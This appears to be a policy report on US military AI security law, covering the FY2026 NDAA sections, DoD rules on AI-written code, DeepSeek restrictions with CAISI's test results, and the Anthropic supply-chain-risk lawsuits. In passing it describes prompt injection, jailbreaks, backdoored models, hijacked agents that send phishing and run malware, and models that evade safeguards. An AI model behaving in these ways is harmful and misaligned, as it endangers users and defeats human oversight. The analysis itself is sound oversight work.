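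The American division leaves a gap for software that recommends targets to an officer, which isn't a weapon but can influence a strike as much as the weapon does. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee's proposals from May 2026, would have the department revise the directive or write new policies within a year to cover such software. The policies would have to include rules on human intervention, testing and audits, and a quick procedure for putting a system back into use after a significant change to its model or data.

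The same document calls for an Army report by 1 December 2026 on tamper-resistant hardware, including gaps in current technology. Such hardware might, for example, erase a detector's weights when someone opens the case. This would deny the crew of the painted lorry their workshop copy, but only if it worked every time, because the enemy needs just one intact drone.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

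Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) each year to set defence policy. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains three sections on the security and assessment of military AI.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Department of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to write and implement a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address threats specific to AI, protect systems throughout their life, draw on industry-recognised frameworks, set standards for testing and monitoring, and provide for staff training. The department also had to review its existing practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

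Congress named the same seven threats as the House's later draft AI Security and Innovation Act, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of them concern language models, and the list omits evasion, which an enemy can carry out with paint. The list isn't meant to be complete, and in the same section Congress separately called for standards to protect systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which could include a patch on a lorry. But a policy based only on the list would protect a ministry's mail assistant better than a drone.

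The report must go further than the policy. It must assess the risks of AI software that staff use without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern, and identify gaps in protection and any extra powers or money the department needs. The report goes to the armed services committees of both houses, but the section doesn't require the department to publish the report or the policy, so a policy could be in force without outsiders knowing what it contains.

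U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to design a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and then to write it into its purchasing rules. The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. It protects more than the finished product because the section defines the technology to include source code, weights, training data, development methods and evaluation software.

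The security a company needs depends on how much harm would follow if someone stole or tampered with its technology. The most capable systems interest the most capable attackers, so they should be protected about as well as national security systems. A company that hosts a chatbot for recruiters would face lighter requirements. Congress told the department to build on what exists, including NIST's publications and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme under which defence contractors show that they protect government information. This should spare companies a second set of audits, but the existing schemes barely cover the risk that a model misreads a picture.

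The framework itself has no deadline. The department only had to update Congress on its progress within the same 180 days.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team under the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer to write a single department-wide framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security. The department may reuse other agencies' assessments, and it must eventually assess every "major" AI system.

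A system counts as major only if it affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm, has at least 500 users in the department each year, and supports military operations or the department's other functions. GenAI.mil easily meets the user threshold, but a detector used by 60 drone crews may not, even if a mistake could get a whole unit killed. The number of users is a reasonable guide to how far a leak or a bad summary would spread. It is a poor guide to the harm a battlefield system could do, because a few operators can make decisions with very large consequences.

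| Section | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Put the AI security policy into effect | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Tell Congress about progress on the contractor framework | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report on current practices and gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish assessing all major systems | 1 January 2028 |

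The last two dates leave seven months for all the assessments. If a supplier replaces its model every 60 days, an assessment from the first month could be three releases out of date by the deadline. The team closes at the end of 2030, when another part of the department takes over its duties.

### Counting the cost of delay

Unusually for a security law, Section 1513 requires the defence secretary, when imposing requirements on contractors, to "weigh the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefits of lower security risks. He must also consider the effect on American technological leadership.

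A military security rule can be judged by a break-even calculation similar to the one for the electricity company, with delay counted as a cost. Suppose a rule on access to model weights would cost a contractor 5 million dollars and delay a new detector by three months, and each month of the detector's use is worth 10 million. The total cost is 35 million. Suppose the rule also lowers the chance that an enemy steals the weights from 10% to 4%, and a theft would do a billion dollars' worth of harm. The expected benefit is 60 million, so the rule is worth having. If the delay is six months, however, the cost rises to 65 million and exceeds the benefit.

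The decision in this example depends on the length of the delay. The contractor knows more about that than anyone else, and it saves money if the department drops the rule. The department has to estimate the rule's benefit from threat reports, and nobody can say with much confidence whether a spy's chance of success is 4% or 8%. A delay is visible as soon as somebody draws up a schedule, whereas the theft may never happen or never be discovered. Officials who follow the instruction honestly could still end up with too little security because the delay is so much easier to document than the benefit.

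Congress provided a partial remedy. It wants the requirements designed so that the department can compare them "in a transparent manner", but doesn't say who should be able to see the comparison. If the department recorded its estimates and later checked them against the actual delays, contractors would find it harder to exaggerate.

The instruction is fairly limited. It applies to the rules that the department imposes on contractors, not to the department-wide policy under section 1512. It allows rules that slow development, and a secretary who thought theft likely enough could impose a very strict one. Ignoring the harm from delay would be a mistake, because soldiers who go without a useful detector for three months may die as a result.

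The Council on Foreign Relations article predicted that security requirements would speed up responsible adoption by building trust. Congress instead treated them mainly as something that slows adoption, and worried that there could be too many. Lawmakers may be wrong, but they evidently didn't think the department was waiting for safer models before adopting AI.

### The department's own guidance

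The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (version 2, July 2025) helps officials adapt the ordinary authorisation procedure to AI. It matches known attack methods, mostly from a public catalogue called ATLAS, to stages in a system's life and to security controls. A team training a detector can look up the threats at that stage and the controls that might reduce them. NIST's overlays are supposed to do a similar job for the whole government but remain unfinished.

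The guide applies to any AI system that the department or its contractors operate. Existing systems don't have to comply at once, but their owners should apply the guide during annual reviews. It also recommends checking a system's outputs as well as its inputs. For example, an assistant that reads hundreds of harmless records might write a summary that needs stricter protection than any of them. In that case, the assistant's owners should consider a higher security rating.

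Little of this is compulsory. The department describes the content as guidance and best practice, and each part of the department decides how much risk to tolerate. But every system still needs an authorisation, and officials may not skip steps or accept "unmanageable risks". If they depart from the usual controls, they must record why, then track and close any weakness that results.

The Department of Defense also hopes that managing these risks will "encourage warfighter trust". This is a mild form of the adoption argument, applied to soldiers instead of buyers. The department offers no evidence that soldiers have refused to use AI because they thought an enemy could fool it.

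The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, makes part of the guide binding. It sets rules for software throughout the department, including national security systems, but exempts research software and early prototypes until they go into acquisition or use. MeriTalk reports that, for proprietary software, developers may use only AI tools that were built to the guide's security requirements and have formal approval. The requirements are therefore mandatory for an AI tool that helps write a drone's code, although they are only advice for the drone's detector.

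Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's instruction treats code from an AI as "unverified input". Security engineers use "input" for anything that reaches a program from outside, and they assume that some of it is hostile. Applying this assumption to AI-written code makes sense because a coding assistant may have read a planted instruction in a software library, or it may have a backdoor like the one in the Sleeper Agents experiment.

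Developers must review and test AI-written code as rigorously as human-written code, looking for security holes and subtle errors. A human must approve any change to functions that matter for safety or security, and the developers remain fully accountable for the result. They must also record the models, versions and important datasets they used, so that if someone later discovers a backdoor in a model, the department can find out which programs were written with it.

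Harper also describes secrecy rules that bar staff from putting non-public code, diagrams or documents into an AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's systems. Suppliers of approved services must promise in their contracts not to train outside models on government data or prompts.

Code review could easily become the weak point. Suppose a team makes 300 changes a week and spends 20 minutes reviewing each, for a total of 100 hours. If AI doubles the number of changes and the team still has only 100 hours for review, each change gets ten minutes. The department calls AI a "force multiplier" for speed and quality, but a team gets the full gain in speed only if it adds enough reviewers to keep up or safely automates some of their work. Otherwise it must limit how much code it writes or review the code less carefully than the instruction requires.

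### The 30-day target

The department's leaders set a different priority, rapid deployment, in their January 2026 AI strategy. The strategy aims to deploy new models within 30 days of release, and its board can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could presumably waive most of the Tailoring Guide, because it is only guidance, and perhaps parts of the software instruction. It can't waive the duties to have a security policy and to assess major systems, because Congress imposed them. It is less clear whether the board could waive individual rules in the policy that section 1512 requires, since the statute lists the policy's subjects but leaves the details to the department.

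The common assessment framework isn't due until June 2027, about 17 months after the strategy. A department that meets its 30-day target could deploy many models before it has an agreed way to assess them.

In May 2026, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed writing the 30-day target into law. Its text would create a framework for putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms, with the goal of deploying them within 30 days of becoming publicly available. The framework would cover GenAI.mil but not software built for a single weapon. It would have to include adversarial testing, supply chain checks, and a register of each system's versions and security status. It would also have to follow the policy and contractor rules from the 2026 act.

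This version of the target is more careful than the strategy's. It is an objective with annual reports to Congress, so an official who needs 45 days to finish testing would not break the law. To save time, the department would reuse evidence from earlier approvals and monitor systems after deployment. As with FedRAMP, the reused evidence would cover the servers better than the new model.

### Reporting incidents

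The subcommittee also proposed a department-wide programme for reporting AI failures. It covers exploitable weaknesses, near misses, and incidents in which a system causes unintended harm, exceeds its approved limits or performs much worse than it should. An incident doesn't have to involve an attacker, so a detector failure caused by fog would go into the same records as one caused by an adversarial patch. This is sensible because the crew reporting a failure often won't know which caused it.

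Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without punishment. An official would sort the reports by whether they need a local or wider response. For the most serious group, the department would have to write a plan and confirm that it had carried out "the mitigation measures, if any" before it went on using the system. If nobody knows how to fix a weakness, the words "if any" would seem to allow a plan with no measures, and the system could stay in use.

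A separate Senate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, concerns what suppliers must disclose. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It would apply to companies whose AI contracts and bids total at least $100 million and that have either spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that did. A small firm that sells its own detector would be exempt, however important the detector was.

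Under the bill described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), these companies would have to explain how they protect their models and who can access the weights, and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still correct. They would also have to disclose thefts, sabotage and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, to the department within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

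OpenAI told the Australians about the break-in at the Medicare portal at least 29 days after recording it internally. The bill's seven-day limit would have required notice about three weeks sooner, if the victim had been the Department of Defense and OpenAI had immediately judged the incident material. But the bill's deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident or decides that it is material. A company that misunderstands its own evidence, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face, can miss an incident for weeks without breaking the rule.

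Banks is mainly worried about spies. In a letter to the defence secretary in October, he warned that an employee of an AI company could steal a model's weights, reveal how the armed forces use it or plant a backdoor in it. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he cited the conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage, but no new case at the companies that supply the department's AI. The danger is still plausible, because an employee with the right access could do what an outsider would need months to attempt. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June takes a softer approach to the problem, offering contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats.

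None of these proposals was law by mid-November 2026. The Senate bill had gone to the Armed Services Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) lists two versions of the fiscal 2027 defence act, one passed by the full House and one from the Senate committee. The two houses still had to agree on a common text, which may differ from what the subcommittee wrote in May. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain because the parties disagreed about total defence spending and Democrats were about to take control of both houses. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", so the rules on AI incidents may have to wait for an agreement on spending. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in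 early January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

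## Which suppliers governments trust

Disclosure rules like those in the Senate bill are meant for suppliers the government wants to keep dealing with. American law also lets officials exclude a supplier they consider a supply-chain risk. Officials have traditionally had hostile or compromised suppliers in mind, but in 2026 the Department of Defense applied the label to Anthropic, an American company whose models it was already using for national security work.

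### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Two American statutes define "supply chain risk". Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that enemies would use the global computer industry to get malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. A standard procurement clause, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), repeats the definition, describing the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system to spy on it, disable it or degrade it.

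The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and applies to agencies across the government. Its definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, is similar but broader.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert | The same, but with "manipulate" for "subvert", and also extract data |
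| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology, including cloud services |
| Supplier's chance to reply before the decision | None in the statute | 30 days, unless the matter is urgent |

Under both statutes, officials must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They must also tell Congress which other measures they considered. The newer statute doesn't let an agency exclude a qualified supplier solely because it is foreign-owned.

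Officials now use "supply-chain risk" for three different worries. The maker of a drone's detector might plant a backdoor in it. The supplier of a ministry's mail assistant might pass letters to a foreign state. A supplier might also openly refuse certain tasks, or withdraw its product once the buyer depends on it.

Hidden tampering fits both definitions easily. Passing letters to a foreign state fits the newer one better, because that statute mentions extracting data. The third worry, that a supplier will withdraw its product, fits only half of each definition, because withdrawal denies the buyer a service but doesn't necessarily sabotage or subvert anything.

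### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments' first worry about DeepSeek's chatbot was where it sent users' data. According to its privacy policy, the company stored this data in China, where the law requires organisations to help the intelligence services. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025. Within weeks, Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems, and several South Korean ministries cut off access. In the United States, Texas banned it from state devices, and the Navy told its personnel not to use it.

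Congress went further in the defence act for fiscal 2026, telling the Department of Defense to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The act also restricted contractors' use of such AI in their work for the department. Congress can ban a company by name, but an agency relying on the 2018 statute would need a reason other than Chinese ownership to exclude a supplier.

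### What CAISI measured

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the models on its own servers.

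| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models |
| Jailbreaks | With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading ones |
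| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |

In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. This is a serious problem for a ministry that wants a mail assistant, but it concerns attacks by outsiders, and lower spending on security could have produced the same result. CAISI reported no backdoor, and because it ran the models on its own servers, the tests couldn't show what DeepSeek does with its customers' data. The tests therefore didn't directly measure either of the first two worries.

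Eric Hartford, a developer who works on open models, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political attack and pointed out that it contained no evidence of spyware or data theft. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, and CAISI's job includes defending American industry's interests abroad. Those are reasons to want an independent test, but they don't make the hijacking result wrong, and anyone can repeat the experiment because the weights are public. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the figures are too old to guide a purchase today.

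### Running a Chinese model at home

A ministry that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them offline on its own machines doesn't send its data to China. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, because nobody can withdraw a file it already has. Open weights therefore protect data well and greatly reduce dependence on the supplier. If an American cloud company hosts the weights instead, the data is still protected from China, but the ministry depends to some extent on the host.

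Hosting a model locally does not change behaviour that is already in its weights. In November 2025 CrowdStrike, which sells security products, reported that 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote for it had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike had used the downloadable weights, so DeepSeek's servers played no part.

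CrowdStrike thought the model might have picked up a negative association with politically sensitive words as a side effect of training it to comply with Chinese rules, and didn't claim that anyone had planted this behaviour. A buyer can't easily tell whether such behaviour is planted or accidental, and a programmer in Tibet gets bad code in either case. A model from any country could contain something similar. A buyer who prefers an American model is judging who trained it and what they might want, and can't confirm that judgement by inspecting the weights.

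### How Anthropic became a supply-chain risk

The dispute with Anthropic was about what the Department of Defense could do with Claude. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance existing law had not foreseen.

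According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree at a meeting on 24 February 2026. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

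Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The same day, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department completed the paperwork under both statutes the following week and gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that its contract terms amounted to a veto over military decisions. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press. In a later declaration, he said that in December Anthropic had told the department it would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions.

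Anthropic replied that it couldn't access the department's systems, see the prompts, change a deployed model or switch it off. Each new version was a separate model, which the department and outside cloud companies tested before approving. The government eventually dropped its claim about deployed models and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the government's case on grounds other than sabotage. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on its product. Whatever the supplier's motives, this uncertainty is a problem for a commander, who needs to know whether a system will do a task.

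### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on the older statute on 27 August. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the company. Lin found no evidence connecting Anthropic's public criticism to a plan for sabotage.

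She also found signs that security was not the real reason. The department had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic in the years before the dispute. Michael wrote his memo after Hegseth had announced the decision. Two days after the memo, and the day after the formal designation, Michael e-mailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Hegseth did not state in his notices to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered.

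On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation in the challenge under the newer statute. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In the majority's view, the statute applies to what a supplier does to a product, even if the supplier has no bad motive.

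The majority also thought the risk was real. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's finding that restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

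The evidence for both incidents looks weaker in the California record. The refusals described there involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the overseas operation, but the company took no action to stop it, and its chief executive told the department that he had no objection.

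| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
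| Result | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

Differences in the statutes' wording can explain the second row but not the two rows on the Constitution. The courts were judging partly different actions, since the California case also covered the president's order and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Even so, they interpreted the government's motives very differently.

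### Whether the designation stands

News reports disagreed about the result because there are two designations. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* said the California injunction kept the ban lifted, but that is true only of the broader orders and the designation under the older statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the designation under the newer statute remains in force, and defence contractors should treat it as a current obligation.

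The Department of Defense can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. It cannot forbid contractors to use Claude in unrelated business, and the government conceded that it had no statutory basis for such a ban. The California court also found that eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Anthropic's products on the president's order, though those agencies can still drop Claude for ordinary reasons.

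This could change, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small number to base a forecast on.

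### Whether an open refusal is sabotage

An open refusal doesn't fit the older definition, because "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" all suggest someone working against the system's owner, usually in secret. A refusal is also poor evidence that a company is planning something covert, since a saboteur would do better to sign whatever the department wanted, keep its access and tamper with the model later. Anthropic risked its access by arguing, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

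The newer definition is less clear-cut. Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary", and "manipulate" is more neutral than "subvert". Both points support the majority. But the same sentence also refers to "maliciously" introducing an unwanted function, and it is hard to see why Congress included that word if introducing one without malice already counts as manipulation.

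Under the majority's reading, nearly all developers of commercial models also "manipulate" their products, because they train them to refuse some requests. An official would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would work, but courts defer heavily to such findings. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

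The department's conduct is easier to explain by a fear of dependence than by a fear of sabotage. Continuing to use a supplier's software for up to six months would be reckless if the department believed the supplier might sabotage it, but sensible if the department only wanted time to switch to a more accommodating supplier.

The case also reverses the usual adoption argument, because the supplier said its system was too unreliable for a critical use and the buyer objected to the restriction.

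### What a buyer can ask for

The department's worry about continuity was legitimate, even if the label was a poor fit. A unit that uses an AI model to plan operations can't have the supplier switch it off partway through, and it can't wait on the phone for the supplier's permission. A buyer can address most of these problems in the contract.

The most useful protection is for the department to hold a fixed copy of the model on machines that the supplier can't reach, so the supplier can't alter it or turn it off. According to the undisputed evidence in California, Claude already worked this way on the department's systems. The contract would also have to let the department keep using that copy for a set time after a dispute, or it might have a working model that it had no right to run.

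A buyer can ask the supplier to list what it has trained the model to refuse, then test the model against that list. If a model refuses none of 1,000 typical tasks, its true refusal rate on such tasks is probably below 0.3%. Such testing would catch refusals like those that troubled the health agency. It wouldn't catch a backdoor, but a supplier that agrees to everything poses the same danger.

Buyers also need enough notice to replace a model. If replacement takes 180 days and the supplier can leave after 30, the buyer has no model for 150 days. A longer notice period closes the gap, and so does a second model that officials have already approved and staff know how to use. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from. If so, the department could have protected itself by choosing one of them and telling its contractors to do the same when working for the department.

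A government can reasonably refuse to buy any model that comes with restrictions on lawful use. Judge Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its suppliers. But such a rule excludes companies that are candid about what their models can't safely do, and gives other companies a reason not to disclose their own models' limits.
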